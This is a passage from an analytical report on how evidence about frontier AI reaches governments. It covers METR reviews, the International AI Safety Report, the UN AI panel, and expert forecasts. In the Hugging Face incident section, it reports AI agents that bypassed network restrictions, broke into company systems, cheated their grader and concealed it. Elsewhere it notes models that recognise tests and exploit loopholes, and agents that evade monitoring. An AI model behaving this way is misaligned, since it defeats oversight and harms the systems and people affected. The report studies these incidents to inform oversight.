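| METR on Anthropic, November | Growth of Anthropic's capability index since October 2025 | Anthropic's growth from March 2024 to October 2025 |
| Google DeepMind, October | Growth of Google DeepMind's own index | Its own earlier trend |
| Kavukcuoglu, November | How much AI contributed to recent models | No stated baseline |

AI can contribute a lot to progress without speeding it up. Suppose a company's index rose by 10 points a year when people did all the research. If new ideas then became harder to find, so that people alone would add only 7 points a year, and AI added the other 3, it would be true both that progress had not accelerated and that AI was a major factor. Kavukcuoglu also credited AI with the faster launch schedule. Faisal counts four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November, but these were variants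 with different trade-offs between speed and depth, and releasing more variants does not mean the frontier is moving faster.

The two explanations of Argon, the first of the four, are harder to reconcile. In October the company attributed Argon's high score to compute and investment. By late November the company's chief was giving self-improvement much of the credit for the whole series. Both could be partly right, since agents that manage experiments make extra compute more useful. But the October statement is based on an index, while the November one is based on an executive's judgement in a newspaper interview, so the October statement deserves more weight on the question of pace.

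Google DeepMind's steady index also does not contradict METR's estimate. Each company compared itself with its own past, and Anthropic's past included a relatively slow period before late 2025. METR's estimate for all developers together was 1.4 times, as one might expect if some companies had sped up and others had not.

The figures on code are compatible too, because Anthropic counts who wrote the code, while Google DeepMind counts whether a person was involved in the change at all. If AI wrote 80% of the changes at a company and people steered or contributed to 88%, then at least 68% would be both AI-written and human-guided. To compare the two companies properly, someone would have to run the same private tests on both companies' internal models and date each model by when most employees first had access to it.

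### Ways of getting the evidence out

Most inside evidence reaches the public through documents the companies write. A *system card* describes a model's test results and safeguards, and is normally published when the model is released. It is usually detailed, but it comes too late to warn anyone about internal use, and unreleased models do not have one. Risk reports like Anthropic's can cover internal models, but the company still chooses the evidence. METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR's objections included the small sample and framing of a staff survey. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report also relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal research tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration.

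An outside reviewer who sees the unredacted version of a company's report can at least tell readers whether the omissions matter. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes how Anthropic tried this in 2025, sharing redacted and unredacted drafts of a report on the risk that its models would sabotage its work. Evaluators embedded in a company can also ask for data that the company did not think to include. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in September 2026 for placing such evaluators in all the leading companies and named METR as a suitable candidate. Sam Altman of OpenAI supported giving independent evaluators access like that of employees.

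The main weakness of this arrangement is that evaluators depend on the company's goodwill for access. METR acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. One member of its team had also discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. Such conflicts will be common, because frontier companies want to hire the people who can interpret their training data. A legal right of access would make evaluators less dependent on goodwill, as would a rule that the company can't end a check once it has begun.

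Confidential reports to governments avoid most of the commercial objection. An official body that received the same figures from every company could compare them. No single company can do this, and METR can do it only where a company invites it. AISI worked largely this way for its first two years. But outside scientists still can't check anything, and the body needs staff who can interpret the data and a government that wants to act on them. Chan and Huamani report that the Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves.

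Only employees can provide inside evidence without the company's permission. The public learned from the Axios report about problems with unreleased models that no system card covered. But employees may see only part of the company's work, and it is hard to judge an anonymous account that the company denies. Legal protection would help mainly by letting employees give documents to a regulator under their own names, instead of giving their impressions to a journalist. It would also have to cover concerns about lawful conduct, because using a dangerous model internally may not be illegal.

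Companies that sell shares also have to tell investors about material risks. According to Cotra, Anthropic said in its filing for a stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI. Based on METR's report, Cotra thinks Anthropic has already met it. A company can be held legally liable for misleading statements in such a filing, so it has more reason to be careful there than in a blog post. But filings are meant to inform investors about risks to the business, so they will seldom contain the data that a safety researcher would want.

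Security is a good reason to withhold some evidence from everyone, at least for a time. Until OpenAI had fixed the flaws, details of how an agent could evade its monitoring would help an attacker, and perhaps a later model trained on them. Trade secrecy is a weaker reason. Anthropic could let a second group of evaluators, bound by the same confidentiality rules, examine what METR saw and publish whether they agree with its assessment. It could also release the redacted estimates after a year, when competitors would gain less from them. The estimates would no longer describe current models, but readers could use them to check whether METR's judgement had been sound and decide how far to trust its next assessment.

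## International expert reports and their interim updates

Few governments can examine the evidence inside AI companies. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI finds that most governments, even in advanced economies, lack the technical staff to keep up with the technology. They therefore depend on scientists to combine company disclosures, outside tests and academic research into one assessment. The *International AI Safety Report*, which grew out of a 2023 summit of governments, and the UN panel, which began work in 2026, are two international efforts that now do this regularly.

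### How the International AI Safety Report is written

In November 2023, governments at the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in England, agreed to support a shared scientific account of advanced AI. The UK government commissioned this account, the International AI Safety Report, and the AI Security Institute runs its secretariat, according to the Office of the Chair. The chair is Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal.

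Bengio leads a writing team of more than 30 people, mostly from universities and research institutes. Governments do not write or approve the text. For the second edition, 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN each nominated one person to an advisory panel. The panel gave technical feedback, but Bengio and colleagues had full discretion over the content.

Planning for that edition began in February 2025, weeks after the first came out, and ran until July. Outside specialists read early drafts. The writers then sent a combined draft to the advisory panel, a group of senior researchers, and reviewers from civil society and industry. The 18 companies that took part included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They could correct mistakes about their own models, but they could also press for gentler wording. The writers decided which comments to accept.

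Where experts disagree, the writers describe the different positions. Under a disclaimer, the text need not represent the views of the chair, any contributor or any government, so a single reviewer can't force the writers to drop a finding by objecting to it.

The second edition came out on 3 February 2026, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), in time for a summit in India later that month. A summit is a useful deadline, but it means the writers must stop accepting evidence by a set date, even if AI companies are about to announce new results. This caused trouble for the first edition, whose writers stopped accepting evidence on 5 December 2024. On 20 December, OpenAI announced test results for o3, which did far better than any earlier model on several of the hardest benchmarks. Before publication on 29 January 2025,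 Bengio added a note saying that AI had become more capable since the writers finished, but the main text stayed the same.

Bengio's team introduced Key Updates in 2025 to shorten this lag. The first, on 15 October, covered new capabilities and what they meant for risk, and the second, on 25 November, covered safeguards and risk management. In May 2025, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4 with extra protections because it could not rule out that the model would help people make biological weapons. The first Key Update reported such precautions about five months later, whereas the second edition came out more than eight months after the release.

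As of early December 2026, the team does not appear to have published a Key Update to the second edition or a date for a third edition. The first update to the first edition came almost nine months after the full report. Ten months have passed since the second edition was published in February, and in that time METR's estimates of AI time horizons have risen from hours to more than a day.

### Three judgements that changed

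At a session in New Delhi shortly after the second edition came out, a moderator asked what had changed since the first. Bengio pointed to the rapid rise of agents that can work for extended periods, according to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026). The evidence was mostly about programming. Bengio and colleagues found that agents could reliably complete some tasks that would take a programmer about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier. By May, Claude Mythos Preview had an 80% time horizon of just over three hours. The judgement that agents were becoming much more independent was still right, but the half-hour figure was now about six times too low.

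The second change concerned biological weapons. The first edition already described models that could write better plans for making pathogens than some experts, but nobody knew how much this would help a novice in practice. Concern had risen by the second edition because several developers, including Anthropic with Claude Opus 4, could no longer rule out that their models would give novices meaningful help. No one had used AI to carry out a biological attack. Being unable to rule out help is weaker evidence than an observed harm, but waiting for stronger evidence would mean waiting for an epidemic.

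Third, the second edition expressed less confidence in safety testing than the first. The first edition warned that testers mostly made spot checks and could miss dangers that appeared in other settings. The second added that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from ordinary use and to exploit loopholes in tests. More spot checks would help find dangers in other settings, but would not help much with models that recognise tests or exploit their loopholes. This also weakens other findings in the report, many of which rest on such tests.

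The second edition lists these developments at the front, so someone who wrote a rule in 2025 based on the first edition can check in a few minutes whether the rule's premises still hold. The list would be more useful if it also included judgements that had not changed and noted whether the writers had looked for new evidence on each. At present a reader can't tell whether the writers confirmed an old judgement or had no time to revisit it.

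### How the UN panel works

In 2024, a UN advisory body proposed a scientific panel on AI modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), as The Star's *AI development cannot be left to market whim, UN experts warn* (2024) reported. The General Assembly created the Panel by consensus on 26 August 2025. The Panel must publish a yearly assessment of AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, and may publish shorter thematic briefs when it thinks them necessary. It must not recommend policies or study military uses.

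According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join the Panel in the autumn of 2025. The Secretary-General proposed 40 of them, chosen for expertise and a balance of regions, disciplines and gender, with no more than two of any nationality. In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, with the United States opposed. Members serve for three years in a personal capacity, must disclose conflicts of interest and promise not to take instructions from any government. They elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as co-chairs.

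The UN had planned for the Panel to present its first annual report at a conference in Geneva on 6 July. But the members first met on 3 March, which left them about three months to write it, and they produced a *preliminary* report instead. They met once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online. Nine rapporteurs from UN bodies supported them, and three other people helped with drafting and editing. The United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary* (2026) records that the General Assembly heard an informal briefing on 19 June. Governments, however, had no right to approve the text.

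The Panel published its report on 1 July. The report has no single stated cut-off for evidence, but its sources include a news story from 1 June, so some of the evidence was only a month old. To publish this quickly, the Panel had to leave wider consultation with outside experts until afterwards, whereas Bengio's other team consults them before publication. The full report is due in May 2027.

The members agreed to the preliminary report by "broad consensus", which means that nobody had to endorse every point. (The text calls their agreement "broad, but not unilateral", presumably meaning "not unanimous".) An example with invented numbers shows why a panel of this size needs such a rule. Suppose each of the 40 members independently objects to 2% of the findings. If every finding needed unanimous support, the share that survived would be

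0.98^40 ≈ 0.45

More than half the findings would disappear, even though each member agreed with 98% of them. The lost findings would often be the newest, which experts have had the least time to agree on.

Broad consensus avoids this, but readers can't tell a finding that all 40 members support from one that eight of them reject. The disclaimer also doesn't set a number of objections at which the Panel must drop a finding or mention the dispute. The Panel does list subjects on which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions, including AI's effect on economy-wide productivity, how far AI raises the risk of deliberate pandemics, and whether existing governance measures work.

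The Panel plans briefs on subjects including the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance measures. Its mandate is permanent, but its funding may not be. It says it could not have done its work without contributions from Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, and losing even one or two of these donors might slow it down.

### The Hugging Face incident

The first brief covered a subject that had not been planned. Over the summer, AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers.

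| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May to July | OpenAI's agents get round restrictions and compromise systems at both companies |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses a breach by an AI agent of unknown origin |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that the agent was its own |
| August | METR reports on its independent investigation |
| 21 September | The UN panel publishes its brief |

According to Willison, when Hugging Face announced the breach, it knew that an automated system had attacked it but not which model was behind the attack. Five days later, OpenAI said the model was its own and called the breach an "unprecedented cyber incident" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*).

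The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* summarises an incident in which AI agents bypassed network restrictions during cybersecurity exercises. The agents communicated between runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate, cheated the system that graded them, and tried to hide the cheating. They also broke into parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. No human directed the individual steps.

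The Panel published its brief 62 days after OpenAI's disclosure. At METR's latest doubling time, time horizons grow by about half in that period, so the brief was still fairly current when it appeared. The Panel could publish this quickly because it already existed and needed nobody's permission to choose a subject or publish. It also didn't have to investigate the breach itself, because both companies had published accounts and METR had examined the evidence. The members also released the brief as an "advance unedited version", and promised to post corrected versions at the same address and keep the earlier ones available.

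Some of the delay came before the Panel could act. Six to eleven weeks passed between the first incidents in May and the first public disclosure, depending on when in May the incidents began. A scientific panel can't shorten that period; doing so would take faster detection inside the companies or a duty to report incidents.

### What the Panel concluded

The Panel uses "loss of control" to mean that people can no longer count on being able to steer an autonomous AI system, keep it within limits or shut it down. Bengio explained that researchers had long expected three conditions to lead to it: a goal that conflicts with what people intended, the ability to pursue that goal, and an environment that allows it. All three were present in this incident, which happened outside a laboratory.

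In its press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says the immediate lesson is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity. The Panel is more concerned that current training methods can produce agents that adopt their own goals, break safety instructions and conceal what they do. A more capable agent is better at finding loopholes and hiding, so stopping the agent in this case does not show that people could stop a stronger one. The Panel also points out that such failures can cross borders, and that no company or country sees enough incidents to recognise every pattern.

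The report declined to estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when one might happen, and added that this uncertainty is not evidence that AI systems will stay controllable. It described how aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity handle dangerous failures, for example by reporting incidents and having outsiders examine them, but it recommended no measures and left that choice to governments.

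These limits seem reasonable for a study of one incident. The case shows that this chain of events can happen, which is useful because some people had doubted it. It can't show how often it would happen, since nobody knows how many similar exercises passed without trouble. To estimate a rate, the Panel would need companies to report how many agent runs they carried out and how many went wrong.

The Panel might have written a worse brief if it had published sooner. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, which the company updated in July, August and September, describes how the company's understanding changed. OpenAI first regarded the breach mainly as a security problem. It later concluded that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks, and that an internal research model was mostly responsible. If the Panel had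 published at the end of July, it would probably have written about network security and missed the question of training.

### Agents and the companies that run them

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) soon criticized the brief in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*. They accept that detailed study of such incidents is valuable, but object that the Panel shifted the blame from the company to the model. Dignum had served on the UN advisory body that proposed the Panel.

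They think the system did what OpenAI built it to do. If developers give an agent a fixed goal, remove the legitimate ways to reach it and enforce the rules weakly, a harmful shortcut is the logical result. They think the Panel chose a case about agents and then treated an ordinary failure of secure design as a new kind of technical danger. In their view, this invites technical remedies and distracts from the people who built the system and their incentives.

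They also criticise the brief's language. One sentence attributes the failure of a program called Artifactory to "agent activity" without mentioning who was running the agents. The Panel explains that words like "goal" and "cheat" are shorthand for observable behaviour and do not imply a humanlike mind. Tucker and colleagues find this caution missing from later passages, including one in which agents "willingly" risk their own reward for the good of the group. They regard an agent's written reasoning as plausible text that readers should not take as a record of its motives.

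The Panel partly answers this in the same disclaimer, where it attributes the behaviour to deliberate corporate choices about training, testing and the access given to agents. Its press release also lists neglected cybersecurity as the first lesson. Much of the evidence does not depend on inferring what the agents intended, since they got past the network restrictions whether or not their notes described a motive. An investigation can also explain a technical failure without excusing the company that neglected to prevent it.

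Still, the critics are right that wording matters to a legislator who reads only the summary. The Panel could write that OpenAI ran agents that caused Artifactory to fail, which is just as accurate and names someone who could have prevented the failure. This change would be easy to make in the next version.

The disagreement over liability is harder to settle. The Panel presents civil liability as one established way to make those responsible for unsafe activity pay, but sees difficulties in proving causation, defining reasonable care and covering losses too large for one company. Tucker and colleagues argue that liability for corporate misbehaviour already gives governments enough reason to act, without relying on disputed predictions of catastrophe. That is a good argument for acting on this incident, but a court normally awards damages after the harm and must decide whether the developer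 could have foreseen it. A careful public account of how agents get round their restrictions makes it much harder for the next developer to claim that the harm was unforeseeable.

### Climate reports and the five-year AI study

The IPCC, on which the Panel was modelled, works far more slowly. Its sixth assessment cycle ran from 2015 to 2023. The authors stopped accepting new papers for the part on physical science on 31 January 2021 and published it that August. Experts and governments review successive drafts, and the IPCC publishes their comments with the authors' replies. Government delegates then approve the summary for policymakers line by line. Even a special report on a single question takes years. Governments asked for one on 1.5°C of warming in December 2015 and received it in October 2018.

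| Assessment | Full report | Faster product | Do governments approve the text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Five to nine years apart | Special reports, after two or three years | Yes, the summary, line by line |
| AI100 | Every five years | None | No |
| International AI Safety Report | About once a year | Two Key Updates in 2025 | No |
| UN panel on AI | Once a year | Thematic briefs, the first in 62 days | No |

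The slow cycle suits climate reports because the planet warms by roughly 0.2°C a decade. A temperature in an eight-year-old report is out by less than 0.2°C, and the reasoning around it usually still holds. Line-by-line approval also means that governments can't easily dismiss a summary at the next negotiation, because they have accepted each sentence. Neither AI group has this advantage. The UN panel can publish within weeks because its findings need no government's approval, but no government has committed itself to them.

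AI also has a slow assessment, Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), which convenes a new panel every five years. It reported in 2016 and 2021. The 2021 report came out 14 months before ChatGPT and remained the study's latest for several years. If time horizons double every seven months, they grow about 380-fold between two such reports, and more recent doubling times make the factor far larger. AI100 is still useful for questions that develop over decades, such as those in its first report, which examined how AI might change transport, health care and other parts of life in a North American city by 2030, but it can't help a regulator decide which models need testing this year.

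### Continuous updating in medicine

In medicine, a systematic review collects every good study on a question, such as whether a drug works, and usually combines the results into one estimate. Like other assessments, these reviews go out of date. Kaveh Shojania and colleagues examined 100 of them in *How Quickly Do Systematic Reviews Go Out of Date?* (2007) and found that half showed signs of needing an update within five and a half years. For 7%, the evidence that signaled this need already existed on the day of publication.

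In a *living* review, the team repeats the literature search on a schedule, often monthly, and adds new studies that meet its criteria to the estimate. If the conclusion changes, the team publishes a new version. This takes a lot of work, so researchers reserve it for questions that matter to decisions, where the evidence is uncertain and more is likely to arrive soon. The risks of frontier AI meet all three conditions.

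The World Health Organization used a living guideline during the Covid-19 pandemic. On 16 June 2020, researchers running a large British trial announced that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduced deaths among severely ill patients. The WHO published the first version of its guideline 78 days later, on 2 September, and added advice on another drug in November. The UN panel was faster, taking 62 days to produce its first brief. However, the WHO told doctors what to do, whereas the panel may not give governments such advice.

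The method would need some changes for AI. A 2020 trial of dexamethasone is still relevant in 2026, because the drug is the same and patients have not changed much, so each new trial makes the combined estimate more precise. In AI, a test from 2024 describes a model that few people still use, and averaging its results with those of a 2026 test would give a precise estimate that describes no actual model. A living assessment of AI would have to replace old results more often than it added to them, so it would never accumulate evidence the way a medical review does.

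Frequent updates could work well for the parts of a report that go out of date fastest. A small team could update the benchmark scores, time horizons and lists of incidents every month, much as Epoch AI does with its capability index. The expert panel would then revisit its judgements only when a measurement moved outside the range it had assumed. For instance, the panel might state that its view of agents holds as long as reliable time horizons stay below two hours. Readers of the February 2026 report would then have known by May that one of its judgements needed another look. Frequent checks produce more false alarms, but each one would only require the panel to hold a meeting.

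### Political balance and overlap

The United States objected to the UN panel as an overreach of the UN's mandate. It nominated an adviser to the first *International AI Safety Report* but is not among the 29 countries that did so for the second. This is awkward because US institutions produced more notable AI models in 2025 than all other countries except China combined, and the country has three quarters of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters.

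Both assessments include American evidence. Two Americans and two Chinese members sit on the UN panel, and American researchers and companies wrote or reviewed much of Bengio's other report. But neither assessment has the backing of the US government, which is best placed to act on the findings, so an official in Washington who dislikes a conclusion can say that the United States never agreed to the process.

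Others might object to the limit of two members per nationality, since expertise in frontier AI is concentrated in a few countries. The UN answers that the rest of the world needs a source it can trust. The UN panel cites a count of 118 countries, mostly in the global South, that take no part in the main discussions of AI governance. Many of these countries could not commission their own assessment and would have good reason to doubt one from the countries that sell them the technology. For them, broad membership is probably worth some loss of specialist knowledge.

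Having two international reports on AI in the same year also looks like duplication. Bengio leads the *International AI Safety Report* and co-chairs the UN panel, and at least two more panel members, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers to the *International AI Safety Report*. The UN panel cites that report several times, including for the evidence dilemma, so a point made in both should not be counted as two independent confirmations.

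The United Nations says its panel fills a gap because it is a permanent scientific body with members from every region, unlike one-off reports or temporary projects. This understates the continuity of the International AI Safety Report, which has now had two editions and two updates. Bengio's team gives a better reason for having both. It limited the report's second edition to risks at the frontier of AI capability, leaving out bias, privacy, copyright and the environment, partly so that the report and the panel's work would complement each other. The remaining overlap is mostly in the frontier risks, where both teams have to follow the same few companies. They could save effort by sharing one regularly updated collection of evidence and writing separate judgements from it.

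### Caution and what it costs

A panel that seeks broad agreement and avoids recommendations may tell governments little. On the most serious question in its brief, the UN panel notes that some experts consider human extinction or marginalisation plausible while others think it highly unlikely, and concludes that no reliable estimate exists. This is accurate, but a minister who already knew that experts disagree would learn nothing new from it.

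Bengio, the Panel's co-chair, spoke much more plainly two days after the brief came out. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, he told the Council that it faced an unprecedented threat and that the companies had no convincing technical solutions. The contrast helps show what the brief leaves out by being restrained. It also creates a risk for the Panel, because listeners may mistake his opinions for the Panel's findings, and governments that dislike the opinions may then distrust the findings.

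Defenders of caution can reply that a report is useful to governments that disagree with each other only if none of them can call it advocacy. They can also point out that the brief was not timid, since it told world leaders that stopping one group of agents would not guarantee control over the next. Neither AI report has to go through line-by-line negotiation, in which a single government can hold out for weaker wording.

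The UN panel's members could provide more information without agreeing any more than they do now. IPCC authors use words with fixed meanings, where "likely" means a probability of at least 66% and "very likely" at least 90%, and they state separately how confident they are in the evidence. The UN panel could go further and publish the spread of its members' views. Suppose 28 of the 40 thought another breach of this severity more likely than not within a year. A minister would learn much more from that than from "experts disagree", and the other 12 would not have to sign anything they did not believe. The second *International AI Safety Report* moved in this direction by including scenarios from the OECD and forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and practised forecasters.

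## Expert forecasts and how they are revised

Measurements in an expert report describe existing AI systems, while forecasts describe later ones. A useful forecast gives a date and a probability, such as a 70% chance that an AI system passes a certain test by the end of next year. Forecasters can revise the probability as evidence comes in, and anyone can score the forecast after the date has passed. A legislator drafting a rule in 2026 for use in 2028 has to assume something about the models of 2028, and a published probability is easier to check than an unstated assumption.

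### Four ways of forecasting

The research group AI Impacts runs large surveys of AI researchers. For the 2023 round, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) questioned 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. Each respondent gives several years for a milestone, with the probability that it will be reached by each one. Analysts then fit a curve to each person's answers and combine the curves, and both steps involve judgement (Adamczewski, 2024, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*). The combined forecast was a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey.

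Each round of such a survey reaches a different set of people, so part of a change in the results between rounds may come from who answered. The Forecasting Research Institute avoids this with the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a standing panel that answers new questions every month for three years. The institute recruited over 300 experts, 60 superforecasters (people with excellent records on other forecasting questions) and 1,400 members of the public.

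LEAP's members have changed their minds only a little. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers that 264 experts and superforecasters gave in summer 2025 and again in spring 2026. They rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 7 is a technology of the decade, like credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, like electricity. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

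A small group can revise its forecasts much faster. The AI Futures Project uses a mathematical model of AI research. Each author chooses the model's inputs, then adjusts the results for factors it leaves out. The group released a new forecast five days after METR published its findings on Anthropic in November 2026.

The fourth method is to extend a trend in benchmark scores, which needs hardly any expert opinion once someone has chosen the curve. AI systems can also forecast by themselves. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a tournament in which ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI bots by an average of 0.26 points per question, a difference that was not statistically significant. A year earlier the gap was 20 points. Bots could therefore soon revise hundreds of forecasts a day at little cost.

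### Scoring a forecast

The usual score for a yes-or-no forecast is the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports 421 people's estimates, made around the start of 2025, of the chance that OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings for its models that year. OpenAI raised all three ratings below.

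| Risk | Median forecast | (p − o)² |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 60% | 0.16 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | 30% | 0.49 |
| Model autonomy | 65% | 0.12 |

The average is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time. But if OpenAI had left the second rating unchanged and all else had been the same, the average would have been 0.12, which is good. Three questions are far too few to judge anyone, especially since fast progress made a "yes" more likely on all three.

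Forecasters get their best expected Brier score by reporting the probability they actually believe. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely and says so can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. If they say 100% instead, their expected score worsens to 0.30.

### Six methods and a later test

In early 2025, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues tested six ways of predicting a model's benchmark scores (*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*). Each method used the model's training compute or its release date to predict the score, either directly or by first predicting a measure of general ability. That measure was the model's Elo rating, which depends on how often users prefer its answers to another model's, or PC-1, which summarises its results on several benchmarks. The researchers fitted each method to the older models in a set of 38 and used it to predict the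 scores of newer ones at the frontier. The table gives the typical error in percentage points.

| Intermediate measure | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Release date probably worked well as a predictor because it reflects better algorithms as well as more compute. Pimpale and colleagues used it with Elo ratings to forecast scores on three harder benchmarks for January 2026. They warned that some of their test periods were only two months long and that their forecasts might be too low because they had not allowed for reasoning models.

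The scores at the end of 2025 are a better test because nobody could have fitted a curve to them in advance. Epoch AI's article gives them alongside the median forecasts of the same 421 people.

| Benchmark | People's median | Extrapolation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 87% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 66% | 82% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; experts score 1) | 1.1 | 0.73 | 1.13 |
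| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | none | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | none | 40.7% |

The extrapolation was slightly closer than the people's forecasts on the first two benchmarks, but much too low on RE-Bench. Pimpale and colleagues had expected AI to match experts on RE-Bench around December 2026, about a year later than it did, although their 95% interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033. They had only scores from lightly tuned agents for that benchmark, and the result covers five of its seven tasks. Extrapolation looks accurate enough for planning tests if planners allow for errors of 15 points or more after a year.

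Epoch AI tested the same general approach more recently, in April 2026, by comparing growth curves. It found that none was clearly best, so forecasts several years out still depend heavily on which curve the forecaster chooses.

### Mostly too slow

Forecasts of AI's effects outside the laboratory were worse than forecasts of test scores. Epoch AI's 421 forecasters expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did.

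Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored a wider set of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. In August 2025, Todd, as a LEAP member, forecast that the best FrontierMath score would be 32% at the end of 2026, higher than most of the panel's forecasts. The best score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026. In spring 2026, the median LEAP expert forecast that the longest 80% time horizon would be 3.4 hours at the end of the year. Before the survey closed, Claude Mythos Preview had reached 3 hours 6 minutes.

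The largest error concerned mathematics. In December 2024, AI Impacts asked over 1,000 researchers when AI would solve a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, and their median answer was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, about 28 years before the median forecast. Todd had forecast a 7% chance of a solution by the end of 2027, which gives a Brier score of 0.86.

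Todd attributes his errors partly to often forecasting something halfway between the old trend and the faster one that began in 2024. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress would last, and the faster trend then continued.

Company leaders, by contrast, were too optimistic, though Todd finds they were only a little so and suggests readers should have assumed that anything a leader promised in six months would take six to 18. Their record looks worse in AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), where only one of the five forecasts settled by September was correct. It predicted that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The misses included Elon Musk's forecast of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The website deliberately collects the loudest predictions and counts a late success as a miss, so it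 probably makes the leaders look worse than they are.

### The revisions of AI 2027

In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, described a future in which an AI company automates its own research and builds superhuman AI during 2027. They considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their medians, the dates by which they thought this had a 50% chance of happening, were later. For example, if someone gives 2027 a 20% chance, each of the next five years 10% and the rest to later dates, the most likely year is 2027 but the median is the end of 2030.

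AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists the median forecasts of Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, two of the scenario's writers. It also explains that several newspapers made the change look too large by comparing the most likely year in the old forecast with the median of a newer one. The dates below are for AI that at least matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

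| When they forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Reasons they gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around January 2025 | 2027 | 2032 | Lifland: early results from the group's model; high RE-Bench scores |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | Kokotajlo: good benchmark scores leave gaps in real work |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 | Lifland: errors in the model; evidence that AI tools slowed programmers down |
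| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | Progress slower than the scenario; early results from a new model |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | The new model, published in December 2025 |

The direction reversed in April 2026, when AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. An Automated Coder is an AI good enough at programming that a company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. The December model relied on METR's time horizons, and in January METR had shortened its estimate of their doubling time.

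By August, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the arrival of the Automated Coder was November 2027, Brendan Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030 (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). The three forecasters had added two other ways to estimate the date, one from AI companies' revenue and one from how much AI speeds up programmers. All three methods gave similar dates, which made the forecasters somewhat more confident.

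In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) first estimated that real progress was about 65% as fast as in the scenario *AI 2027*, and the August estimate was 70–90%. The blog Second Thoughts objected that the 65% came mainly from benchmarks and data-centre construction, while the speed-up of AI research was only 17% of what the scenario had at that point. Someone replied on the blog that revenue, a measure of real use, had since overtaken the scenario's figure.

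The next revision was much larger. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated from METR's report that AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. METR had estimated that the pace had doubled and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the doubling, which gives 2^0.8, or about 1.7. That put the acceleration five months ahead of *AI 2027*. The chance of this was less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's August forecast, the most aggressive of the group's.

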